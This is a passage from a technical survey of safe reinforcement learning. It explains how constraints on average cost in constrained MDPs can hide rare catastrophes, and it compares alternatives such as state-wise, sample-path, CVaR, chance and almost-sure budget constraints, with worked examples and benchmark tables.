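S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ζ is the largest margin by which any policy satisfies the constraint. The relaxed figure matches the known lower bound for an MDP with no constraint, so if a small violation is allowed, the constraint adds almost nothing to the number of episodes needed. The strict figure is larger by a factor of H²/ζ². When H is ten steps, that means 100 times as many episodes for a margin of 1 and 10,000 times as many for a margin of 0.1.

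The extra factor comes from uncertainty about the cost. If the agent's estimate may be wrong by Δ, it has to aim for d − Δ to be sure of meeting the limit. It could do this by following the policy with the largest margin in a fraction Δ/ζ of episodes and the best feasible policy in the rest. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, this loses at most HΔ/ζ in expected reward per episode. Keeping that loss within ε requires Δ to be at most εζ/H, whereas under relaxed feasibility Δ can be as large as ε. The strict case therefore needs cost estimates that are H/ζ times as precise, which takes H²/ζ² times as much data.

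For the delivery robot, the largest margin is 0.04. If its cost estimate may be wrong by 0.01, it has to aim for a cost of 0.03. To do that, it uses the long road's policy a quarter of the time and the best policy otherwise, which lowers its reward from 7.6 to 7.2.

A better algorithm can't remove the dependence on ζ in general. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proved a lower bound on the number of samples proportional to 1/(ε²ζ²) for discounted problems, even when the agent has a generative model, a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) also tightens the constraint and finds that the same factor suffices for long-run averages, so the effect is not specific to discounting.

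*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) had already used a tighter limit to reduce the number of samples from order 1/ε⁵ to 1/ε², also with a generative model. For ε = 0.1, this reduces the number from 100,000 to 100, ignoring other factors. But if the designer tightens the limit too much, no feasible policy may remain. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) therefore has to estimate the available margin first.

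In these results, "zero violation" refers to the returned policy. Liu and colleagues also bound the violation during learning, but they use the measure that allows cancellation. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) warns that the guarantees in this literature are not interchangeable.

### Violations measured in deep RL

Deep RL agents that start with no prior knowledge still fail thousands of times during training. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this number by adding to the agent's state a prediction of how many steps away the nearest unsafe state is. They trained a separate network on experience from many past policies to predict a probability for each range of distances.

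The aim is to prevent both accidents and excessive caution. In a small grid world surrounded by water, an agent penalised for early falls learned to move back and forth between two or three squares and rarely reached its goal. When Mani and colleagues gave it the distance to the water, it explored more widely and found the best route.

They then added learned predictions to four existing algorithms. The table shows total failures or costs during training on two simulated tasks, averaged over five seeds:

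| Algorithm | Dropped pens, original | Dropped pens, with predictions | Driving cost, original | Driving cost, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 | 4,797 | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| TRPO with PID control | 6,629 | 5,311 | 2,471 | 2,001 |
| Saute RL | 9,100 | 6,316 | 10,170 | 8,682 |
| CRPO | 5,752 | 4,626 | 2,966 | 2,889 |

The predictions reduced dropped pens by 20% to 31%. The gain in driving was smaller, and negligible for CRPO. CPO's success rate in driving rose from 9% to 47%, so the agents did not become safer by doing less. But even the best agent dropped the pen more than 4,600 times, which would be unacceptable for most real equipment. Mani and colleagues acknowledge that counting steps to a hazard can make the start of a long one-way track look safe, even though the agent can no longer avoid the hazard at its end.

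Agents that start from a safe policy have done much better. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* introduces SOOPER, which begins with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the agent takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 15, SOOPER allows an action with a forecast of 8 but switches to the cautious policy if the forecast is 11.

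The forecast comes from several neural networks that model the environment, and it is more pessimistic where they disagree. The agent also practises inside this learned model, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from then on, so the agent learns to avoid the takeover only when it can earn more.

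On five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy, SOOPER's highest recorded cost during training stayed within the limit. It earned at least as much reward as any competing method that also met the limit. The recorded costs were averages over 128 runs, so individual episodes could still have exceeded the limit. In five training runs on a small, real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit and roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward.

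SOOPER's proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every plausible model of the environment and that the learned model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The experiments support the method on these tasks, but a designer must obtain such a policy before training starts.

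## What a bound on average cost permits

The constraint in a CMDP limits a single number, J_c, which averages cost over starting states, random outcomes and time. The main criticism of the framework is that low cost in some cases can offset high cost in others, so a feasible policy may be dangerous from certain starting states, in certain episodes or at certain steps. A better learning algorithm would not remove the problem, because it affects even the exact solution of the linear program.

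Roboticists often use a stricter definition of safety. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, call a system safe only if it always stays within a set of safe states, whichever of them it starts in. A single collision makes a system unsafe by this definition, however many trips go well.

### Averaging over start states

Suppose a delivery robot makes one trip a day, fog occurs on 5% of days, and the robot's policy crashes on 80% of foggy trips but never in clear weather. Its expected cost is

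0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.04,

which meets a limit of 0.04. If fog occurred on only 4% of days, the policy could crash on every foggy trip and still be feasible.

Optimisation can push a policy towards this pattern. An algorithm that maximises reward uses the cost allowance where a given amount of risk yields the most reward. If avoiding a crash in fog means giving up more reward than avoiding one in clear weather, the best feasible policy takes its risks in fog.

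*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) describes two "fatal flaws" in a limit that averages over start states. Any particular start may be unsafe as long as the average is within the limit, and the designer can't tell which starts are unsafe. The paper illustrates this with emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop from v m/s, or 40 metres from 20 m/s. At that speed, it will hit an obstacle 30 metres away whatever it does, but it can stop if the obstacle is 60 metres away. J_c counts crashes from both distances alike, so a feasible policy may crash from 60 metres if enough other starts are easy. In the paper's test, a method with the ordinary constraint performed poorly at identifying which starts were safe.

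Ma and colleagues' method limits the expected cost from every starting state for which some policy can meet the limit. The multiplier becomes a function of the state, λ(s), which a neural network learns. It grows without bound for starting states from which no policy can meet the limit. In the fog example, the robot could then crash on at most 4% of foggy trips and 4% of clear ones. This constraint still averages over all the episodes that begin in the same state. Ma and colleagues add that limits on percentiles of the cost would not protect individual starting states, because they pool all the starting states, as a limit on the overall average does.

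A stricter constraint normally lowers the reward. In the earlier example with two depots, half the trips started in the south, where collisions never happened, and the robot could take the short road on 80% of northern trips. A separate limit for northern starts would reduce this to 40%, and the average reward of a northern trip would fall from 9.2 to 7.6. Ma and colleagues prove that the state-wise constraint never yields less reward than the ordinary one under convexity assumptions that they concede may be a little strong. The two-depot example shows that this result does not hold in general.

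*Safe Score Matching* (2026) makes the same objection for systems with deterministic dynamics. If the policy is deterministic too, nothing is left to chance once an episode has begun, but some trajectories can still be unsafe because the constraint averages over where they start. (When developers train a language model under such a constraint, the average runs over prompts.)

### Averaging over episodes

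A policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of 100, and no cost in the others, has the same expected cost as a policy with a cost of 1 in every episode. The difference hardly matters if the cost is electricity, but it matters a great deal if 1 stands for a scratch and 100 for a destroyed robot. *SteinGate* objects that a policy can meet the limit by balancing rare catastrophes against many safe runs.

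Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that the Lagrange multiplier λ also can't distinguish two policies with the same average cost, because both change λ by the same amount.

They also measured how unevenly trained policies spread their cost across episodes. They ran each policy for 100 episodes on Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 25, and calculated the average cost of the ten worst episodes. The table shows results, averaged over three or four training runs, for the only task on which they tested all five algorithms. SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience.

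| Method | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 25.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 25.7 |
| FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 25.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 10.2 |
| CPO | 19 | 139 | 2.9 |

Only CPO had an average cost within the limit. The worst 10% of its episodes produced about 73% of its total cost, while the other 90% had an average cost below 6. CPO looks safe on the usual measure even though its worst episodes had costs more than five times the limit.

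The other results are weaker evidence that a limit on average cost can permit dangerous episodes, because those policies exceeded the limit on average too. So did the policies in the two harder tasks, where the worst tenth of episodes cost between 10 and 18 times the limit. The direct evidence for a policy that is safe on average but dangerous in its worst episodes comes from three runs of one algorithm, which earned very little reward. Some episodes can far exceed a limit that the average meets, but these experiments don't show how common this is among policies that meet the limit and perform well.

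*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard constraint and explains that bounding expected cost does not guarantee that every trajectory stays within d. Its safety theorem holds with high probability over the learning process. A probability of 99% would mean a 99% chance that every policy the agent deploys has an expected cost within the limit, not that 99% of episodes are safe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) also describes methods of this type as ensuring safety only in expectation, and develops a safety filter instead.

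### Averaging over time

Discounting lets a policy reduce its cost by crashing later. With γ = 0.99, a certain crash at step 500 counts as

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066,

about a sixth of the limit of 0.04. Any single crash after step 320 would meet that limit even if it were certain, and delaying a crash by 69 steps halves its cost.

Benchmarks usually report undiscounted totals, which avoids this problem in published results but not necessarily in training. Tetteh and Fleming note that the implementations they tested train their value estimates on discounted costs.

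Even an undiscounted total does not show how severe the worst step was. Suppose the cost is the number of degrees by which a motor exceeds its rated temperature, added up over an episode, with a limit of 50. Running one degree too hot for 50 steps has the same total cost as running 50 degrees too hot for a single step, but the first may be harmless and the second may destroy the motor. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a major limitation of CMDPs and constrains the maximum cost along a trajectory instead.

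*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) objects that an excess at one step can be offset by a lower cost at another. Its measure of violation sums only the excesses, as strong violation does for whole episodes. This measure no longer averages over time, but it still averages over random outcomes because it uses the mean cost of each step. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses isolated unsafe actions by a policy that meets its budget in expectation. It converts the remaining budget into a cost threshold for each action.

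### Repeated use

A limit of 0.04 can sound small because it refers to a single trip. If a robot makes 25 independent trips, each with a 0.04 chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash is

1 − 0.96²⁵ ≈ 0.64.

If each trip independently has a 0.04 chance of a crash, the chance of at least one crash in 100 trips is 98%. To keep the chance of any crash in 25 trips down to 0.04, the designer would have to set the limit for each trip at about 0.0016. Choosing that limit requires the designer to know how often people will use the policy. A limit that was reasonable for a trial with one robot may be far too loose for a fleet.

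Crashes may also come in clusters. Suppose 25 robots each make one trip on the same day. If their crashes are independent, the company has at least one crash on 64% of days. If they all follow the policy that fails in fog, the company has no crashes on 95% of days and about 20 on each foggy day. Both fleets average one crash a day, so both meet the limit.

### Costs for which an average is enough

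Some of these objections disappear if the designer chooses the cost carefully. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, nothing else has a cost, and there is no discounting. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of a crash. Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe (2023) set up their problem this way in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning*, for an agent that must reach a target while avoiding an unsafe set. With this cost, no rare episode can cost 100, but a low average can still mask a dangerous start state.

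With discounting, the average cost underestimates the crash probability. In an episode of at most T steps, a crash adds at least γᵀ to the discounted cost, so the crash probability is at most J_c/γᵀ. For γ = 0.99 and T = 500, this bound is about 152 times J_c. To guarantee a crash probability of at most 0.04, a designer would need to limit the average discounted cost to about 0.00026.

If episodes continue after a failure, the designer can count unsafe steps. The expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of having at least one, so a limit of 0.04 on the number also limits the probability to 0.04. But a policy can meet that limit on the probability and still exceed it on the number. A robot with a 1% chance of getting stuck in a hazard for 100 steps has an expected count of 1, so the limit on the number excludes its policy even though 99% of its trips are safe.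 Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state that a suitable cumulative cost can imply a limit on the probability of failure, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. The designer can make the two limits equivalent by adding to the state a record of whether a failure has already happened, and counting only the first one.

When costs are never negative, the average also limits how often large costs can occur. Markov's inequality states that an episode's total cost C satisfies

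P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

With an average cost of 1, at most 1% of episodes can cost 100 or more, and the policy with one such episode in 100 reaches this bound exactly. With an average of 25, up to a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at most ten times the overall average. In Tetteh and Fleming's test of CPO, this bound was 190, and the worst tenth averaged 139. To guarantee an average of at most 25 in the worst tenth, a designer could limit the overall average to 2.5, though this may rule out policies whose cost is evenly spread. Limits on conditional value at risk apply to the worst fraction directly. These bounds fail if costs can be negative, because negative costs in ordinary episodes can offset a catastrophe.

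For many resources, the operator cares about the average. If a trip uses 100 watt-hours on average with a standard deviation of 30, then 1,000 independent trips use 100 kilowatt-hours on average, with a standard deviation of less than one kilowatt-hour. Trips that use too much are offset by trips that use less, because the operator pays one electricity bill for all of them. Tyre wear across a fleet and average delay in a network are similar.

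The right constraint depends on who bears the cost. Low average energy use does not help a drone whose battery runs out over water. For drone networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes limits on delay, which may be statistical, from a battery reserve, which may apply to a whole mission.

A designer can also set separate limits on narrower averages. If the state records the weather, the designer can add a second cost that counts only crashes in fog and give it a limit of 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. The robot may then crash on at most 4% of foggy trips. The problem is still an ordinary CMDP, with two constraints. This approach works for a few conditions that the designer can name in advance, but not for every state where a robot might start.

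### A limit of zero

If costs are never negative, a limit of zero on their expected sum requires every cost to be zero with probability one, so safe steps or episodes cannot compensate for unsafe ones. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) prove a corresponding result for individual states in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They show that the expected future cost from a state is zero if and only if the policy stays safe from there onward.

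Any positive discount factor γ works in this case, including the one already used for the reward, because a positive cost stays positive when multiplied by γᵗ. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári suggests forbidding states by giving them a reward of −1 and setting both the limit and the discount factor to zero. But with a discount factor of zero, only the first step counts, so the agent could enter a forbidden state at the second.

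When the cost limit is zero, no policy is strictly feasible, because no policy can have a cost below zero. The earlier bounds that divide by a safe policy's margin below the limit therefore no longer apply.

There may also be no feasible policy. If the long road had a collision risk of one in a million, both roads would break the limit, and the constraint would not rank the safer one higher. Ganai and colleagues argue that a strict requirement of zero risk is impractical in random environments, because even the safest policy may have some chance of entering an unsafe state from much of the state space. They also observe that designers usually set the limit above zero, which is incompatible with hard requirements such as avoiding collisions.

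Neural-network policies commonly draw each action from a bell curve, which gives every range of actions some probability, including dangerous ones. Such a policy may therefore have a small positive average cost even after perfect training. Tests also cannot establish that a risk is zero. After 300 independent trips without a collision, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk of a collision per trip is still about 1%.

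### Haviv's example

A limit on an average can also lead to odd decisions partway through an episode. Bellman's principle of optimality holds in ordinary MDPs, so an optimal policy is still optimal from every state it reaches. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the principle can fail under a constraint on expected frequencies.

Haviv's process starts in state x and ends up in one of three groups of states, which it never leaves. From x, it moves to group 1 or to state y with equal probability. The agent makes its only decision in y, where action a leads to group 2 and action b leads to group 3. Some states in each group are bad, and the expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125.

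| Destination | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (by chance) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Group 2 (action a) | 10 | 0.05 |
| Group 3 (action b) | 20 | 0.1 |

From x, action a gives an expected share of

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125,

which just meets the limit. Action b gives 0.15. Choosing b with even a small probability breaks the limit, so the only feasible policy, and therefore the optimal one, is always to choose a. But if the process had started in y, action b would have given a share of 0.1, well within the limit, and twice the reward. The policy that is optimal from x is not optimal from y, even though it can reach y.

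Once the process is in y, it can no longer enter group 1, yet the bad states in group 1 are why the agent must not choose b. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) connects this to time consistency, citing Alexander Shapiro's definition that optimal decisions in any state should not depend on scenarios the decision maker already knows cannot happen.

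The problem matters in practice for agents that replan as they go. An agent that solved Haviv's problem again in y, with the full limit of 0.125, would switch to b. Across many runs, its share of time in bad states would be 0.15, even though each plan met the limit when the agent made it.

Many RL papers avoid the example by assuming that every policy settles into a single group of recurring states. Misra and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when an agent must reach a target and avoid an unsafe set, because these are two separate groups of states that the agent cannot leave. It therefore excludes a large class of safety problems.

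### Adjusting the limit along the way

Chong and colleagues recover a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit at each state the process reaches. In Haviv's example, group 1 accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the overall limit of 0.125. That leaves 0.025 for runs that reach y, which are half of all runs, so the residual limit at y is

0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05.

Under this limit, action a is the best feasible choice at y, so the original policy is optimal there after all. Chong and colleagues describe the difference of 0.075 as the part of the constraint that the process has "spent" going from x to y.

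Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, use the same idea to make dynamic programming work. They add the remaining limit to the state, and the agent chooses an action and a new limit for each possible next state. For a constraint on expected cost, the immediate cost plus the average of the new limits must not exceed the current limit. In Haviv's example, the limit of 0.125 at x rises to 0.2 in group 1, where the process had bad luck, and falls to 0.05 at y, where it had good luck. The new limits average 0.125.

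Replacing the average with another measure of the total cost would not by itself restore consistency. In one of Chow and Pavone's examples, the first step has a cost of 0 or 10 with equal probability. A policy that always incurs 10 at the second step has a total of 10 or 20, so its variance is 25. If the limit on variance is below 25, the agent instead chooses a policy that incurs 20 at the second step when the first cost was 0, and 10 otherwise. The total is then always 20 and the variance is zero, but the agent has met the constraint by making its good outcomes worse.

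Chong and colleagues doubt that Haviv would accept a residual limit, and they illustrate why with an example they call "squander or save". A person wants the expected share of time spent broke to be at most 0.3, and has a small probability ε of winning a lottery. After losing, a person who saves is broke 20% of the time and one who buys a yacht is broke 40% of the time. The best choice after losing is to save, which uses less than the limit. The residual limit after winning is then

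[ 0.3 − 0.2(1 − ε) ] / ε = 0.2 + 0.1/ε.

For ε = 0.1, this is 1.2. The fraction of time a winner spends broke cannot exceed 1, so the constraint has no effect on a winner, who may squander everything. This is because winning is so rare that what happens afterwards barely changes the average. Chong and colleagues stress that it has nothing to do with a winner being able to afford more.

Chow and Pavone study a version with ε = 0.1 in which a winner who squanders is always broke. They give saving in both cases as the optimal policy, but by their own figures, squandering only after a win is better. It has an expected cost of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, which is within the limit, and an expected satisfaction of 14, compared with 12 for always saving. A correct calculation therefore produces the behaviour that worried Chong and colleagues.

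The fog example has the same structure. Trips in clear weather use none of the limit of 0.04, so the residual limit on foggy days is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, which is the crash rate of the policy described at the start. Adjusting the limit makes the agent's decisions consistent with its original plan but does not protect people in rare situations. Misra and colleagues also object on principle to safety guarantees that change with past outcomes, and instead impose the same limit from every state in which the process has not yet ended. In Haviv's example, b remains infeasible under this rule because it still breaks the limit at x.

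### Constraining each run's long-run average

Ross and Varadarajan (1989) studied a stricter alternative in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*. Their constraint requires the long-run average cost of a single complete run of the process (a sample path) to be within the limit with probability one, so a run with a low average can't compensate for a run with a high one.

In the earlier fleet example, each robot draws one road at random and keeps it permanently. The expected long-run collision rate is 0.04 per trip, but 40% of the robots have a rate of 0.1. If each robot instead draws a new road at random before every trip, its own long-run rate is 0.04 with probability one. A limit of 0.04 on the expected average allows both arrangements, but the sample-path constraint rules out permanent assignment.

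Ross and Varadarajan show that the two constraints are equivalent for some classes of MDP but lead to different policies in many others. A problem with a limit on the expected average may have no nearly optimal stationary policy, unlike the discounted problems described earlier. They prove that nearly optimal stationary policies exist under the sample-path constraint if the agent can get from any state to any other and at least one policy meets the constraint. They also give a linear-programming algorithm for finding these policies. Their 1991 paper, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*, extends the existence result to processes that, like Haviv's, can settle into separate groups of states.

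Haviv recommended this type of constraint because it does not violate Bellman's principle. It applies the same limit to rare branches as to common ones. In the lottery example, it forbids a winner from squandering the money, because the winner's own share of time spent broke would then exceed 0.3.

The constraint still averages over time, so a robot that crashes a hundred times in its first week and never again has a long-run average cost of zero. The constraint can also be impossible to meet. In Haviv's example, half of all runs enter group 1, where the share of bad states is 0.2, so no policy keeps that share within 0.125 on every run.

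Chong and colleagues conclude that a designer should constrain only what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, this means limiting the share of bad states in groups 2 and 3, but not in group 1, which the agent cannot avoid. Action b is then feasible and optimal from both x and y, but the overall share of time in bad states rises to 0.15. This is acceptable if the limit of 0.125 was meant as a standard for the agent's choices. If it was meant as a cap on total harm, the agent has to choose a and keep to that choice in y, even though b looks better from there.

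## Constraints on the distribution of total cost

A designer can keep the limit on an episode's total cost, C, but apply it to something other than the average. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, lists four versions of the constraint:

- Expectation: E[C] ≤ d
- Almost sure: C ≤ d with probability one
- Probability: P(C > d) ≤ δ
- Variance: Var(C) ≤ d

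The expectation version is the ordinary CMDP. The probability version is a chance constraint, and with δ = 0 it becomes the almost-sure version. RL researchers also limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes.

### The same limit on different quantities

Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its mean cost is 1. The worst 5% of its episodes consist of the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing. Their average is

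(0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05 = 20.

The table compares this policy with two others whose cost never varies.

| Cost of an episode | Mean | P(C > 25) | Variance | Average of worst 5% | Average of worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 in 1% of episodes, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 20 | 100 |
| Always 30 | 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If a chance constraint allows 5% of episodes to cost more than 25, the policy with the rare cost of 100 satisfies it, and would still satisfy it if that cost were 10,000. The constraint also gives the agent no reason to limit further cost once an episode has passed 25. A variance limit of 50 rules out this policy but allows the one that always costs 30, which has zero variance.

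CVaR does depend on the size of the rare costs, but whether a limit rules out a policy also depends on α. A limit of 25 on the worst 5% allows the policy with the rare cost of 100, while the same limit on the worst 1% rules it out. A CVaR limit also implies both a chance constraint and the ordinary constraint on mean cost. If the worst 5% of episodes average at most 25, then at most 5% of episodes can cost more than 25, and the overall mean is at most 25.

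Piunovskiy points out that a chance constraint limits the expected value of a variable that equals 1 if C exceeds d and 0 otherwise. If the state records the cost so far, the designer can assign a cost of 1 at the end of each episode in which C exceeds d. The problem is then an ordinary CMDP with a larger state.

Variance does not fit this pattern because it contains the square of an expected value. Piunovskiy describes a 1980 method by Sniedovich that uses the fact that Var(C) is the minimum of E[(C − u)²] over all numbers u. For a fixed u, the agent receives a penalty of λ(C − u)² at the end of the episode, which dynamic programming can handle if the state records the cost so far. The designer then searches for the best u.

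### Learning from the worst episodes

Most methods for optimising CVaR use a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR = the minimum over η of η + E[ (C − η)₊ ] / α,

where (C − η)₊ is the amount by which C exceeds η, or zero if it doesn't. For the policy with the rare cost of 100 and α = 0.05, setting η = 50 gives 50 + 0.5/0.05 = 60, and setting η = 0 gives 1/0.05 = 20, which is the minimum. The best η is the cost at which the worst fraction α begins.

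For a fixed η, a CVaR limit is a limit on an expected value, so a Lagrange multiplier λ can enforce it. The algorithm subtracts λ/α from the agent's return for each unit by which the episode's cost exceeds η, and it adjusts the policy, η and λ together. The best action can depend on the cost accumulated so far, so the state has to include that cost. *Return Capping* (2025), which maximises the CVaR of reward, adds the running total of rewards to the state for the same reason.

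The main drawback of a CVaR limit is that it requires many samples. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes the common approach, in which the agent runs N episodes and updates its policy using only the worst αN. With 1,000 episodes and α = 0.05, it ignores 950 of them. A small batch may also contain no high-cost episodes. If 1% of episodes have a total cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of 0, a batch of 100 episodes misses the costly ones with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and the estimated CVaR is then 0 instead of 20.

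A smaller α makes the gradient of the tail penalty harder to estimate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the size of the true gradient does not depend on the tail's probability. But the estimate uses only the worst fraction α of the episodes, each weighted by 1/α, so its variance grows roughly like 1/α. Moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% therefore takes about five times as many episodes for the same precision.

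*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) reports that direct gradient updates under a CVaR constraint are fragile, and uses PPO's clipping to stop extreme episodes from producing huge updates. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* instead adds a term based on quantiles of the return, so training can use every episode.

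### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An almost-sure limit requires neither a multiplier nor an estimate of the tail. For costs that are never negative, Piunovskiy converts it into an ordinary MDP:

1. Add the remaining budget, z, to the state. It starts at d.
2. After each step with cost c, update it to (z − c)/γ.
3. Make the reward minus infinity if z is negative.
4. Solve the new MDP, in which the policy chooses actions from both s and z.

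Dividing by γ expresses the budget in terms of the next step's costs. If the budget is 10, γ is 0.9 and the first step incurs a cost of 4, then 6 is left. A cost at the next step counts 0.9 times as much, so the budget from that step on is 6/0.9 ≈ 6.67. Without discounting, the update is z − c.

Once the budget is overspent, it stays overspent, so any policy that might exceed the limit has an expected reward of minus infinity. Every other policy has the same expected reward as before. The best policy in the new MDP is therefore the best one that always stays within the limit, and it can be deterministic.

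Suppose a robot has to drive two stretches of road with an energy allowance of 4 units. On each stretch, driving slowly earns a reward of 6 and uses 1 unit. Driving fast earns 10 and uses either 1 or 3 units, with equal probability.

| Constraint | Best policy | Expected reward | Chance of exceeding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use at most 4 | Fast twice | 20 | 25% |
| At most a 10% chance of exceeding 4 | Fast, then fast if 3 units remain; if 1 remains, fast with probability 0.4 | 18.8 | 10% |
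| Never more than 4 | Fast, then fast only if 3 units remain | 18 | 0 |
| Never more than 4, budget not in the state | Fast once and slow once | 16 | 0 |

The robot earns 2 fewer units of reward when the state leaves out the budget, because it has to prepare for the worst case even after a lucky first stretch.

Piunovskiy warns that an almost-sure limit, like a limit of zero on the average, often has no feasible policy. An almost-sure limit is better suited to resources whose use the agent controls. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) assumes that an action that uses no resources is always available, so blocking actions that would exceed the remaining budget is enough to stay within it. The paper contrasts resource use with collisions and low blood sugar, which depend on random future events.

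In Piunovskiy's example, a server can work faster at a fixed extra cost per period, and it turns customers away when it is busy. With a hard limit on total extra cost, the only optimal policy is to work faster whenever there is a customer and enough budget left. A similar problem that limits the average instead has many optimal policies.

### Sauté RL

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) brought this construction to deep RL by changing the environment instead of the learning algorithm. A software wrapper adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the reward with a fixed penalty, n, whenever the budget is negative. Any standard algorithm can then learn in the modified environment.

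The penalty has to be finite for a neural network to learn from it. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty n grows. With a finite penalty, however, the agent may still accept a small chance of exceeding the cost budget if the reward is large enough.

In one test, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright but incurred a cost near a certain angle. Sootla and colleagues added the wrapper to PPO, TRPO and soft actor-critic, trained each with five seeds, and tested each policy for 100 episodes. With the wrapper, every episode stayed within the budget of 30, whereas CPO and the multiplier methods exceeded it in some episodes. Sootla and colleagues describe the wrapped policies as safe with probability one, but even 500 episodes without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of about 0.6%.

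On a double-pendulum task, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian met the average limit by favouring reward from some starting states and safety from others. TRPO with the wrapper had the best overall results. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the budget from the state, the agent became too cautious and left much of the budget unused. Raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and above produced more of them, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

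The budget is the starting value of z, so the designer can change it after training. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 met budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only with a budget of 60.

In Safety Gym, a few episodes still exceeded the limit, and a few others earned so little that they lowered the average reward. Sootla and colleagues also tested a CVaR limit on the worst 1% of episodes as an approximation to an almost-sure limit. It was fairly competitive in Safety Gym but failed on a robot-arm task, and many episodes still had very high costs. (They write α = 0.01 for this test, although in their formula for CVaR that value would mean the worst 99%. Papers differ on whether α is the size of the tail or of the rest.)

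This approach had the worst safety results of the safe RL methods compared in later tests by Tomilin and colleagues and by Mani and colleagues. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent violations during training. They also acknowledge that each constraint adds a dimension to the state, which may increase the number of samples needed.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the remaining budget without the fixed penalty to rule out actions when an agent learns from recorded data.

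### Penalising only the excess

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, keep the budget in the state but use a multiplier to limit the average excess, E[(C − d)₊], to nearly zero. An episode below the limit then can't compensate for one above it. They compared this constraint with a limit on mean total cost, using a Safety-Gymnasium task where a car drives to a goal. The limit was 25, and they tested each of five training runs for 1,000 episodes.

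| Limit applies to | Budget in state | Budgets used in training | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes above 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | No | One | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% | 48 |
| Mean | Yes | One | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% | 54 |
| Mean | Yes | Many | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46 |
| Excess | Yes | One | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33 |
| Excess | Yes | Many | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31 |

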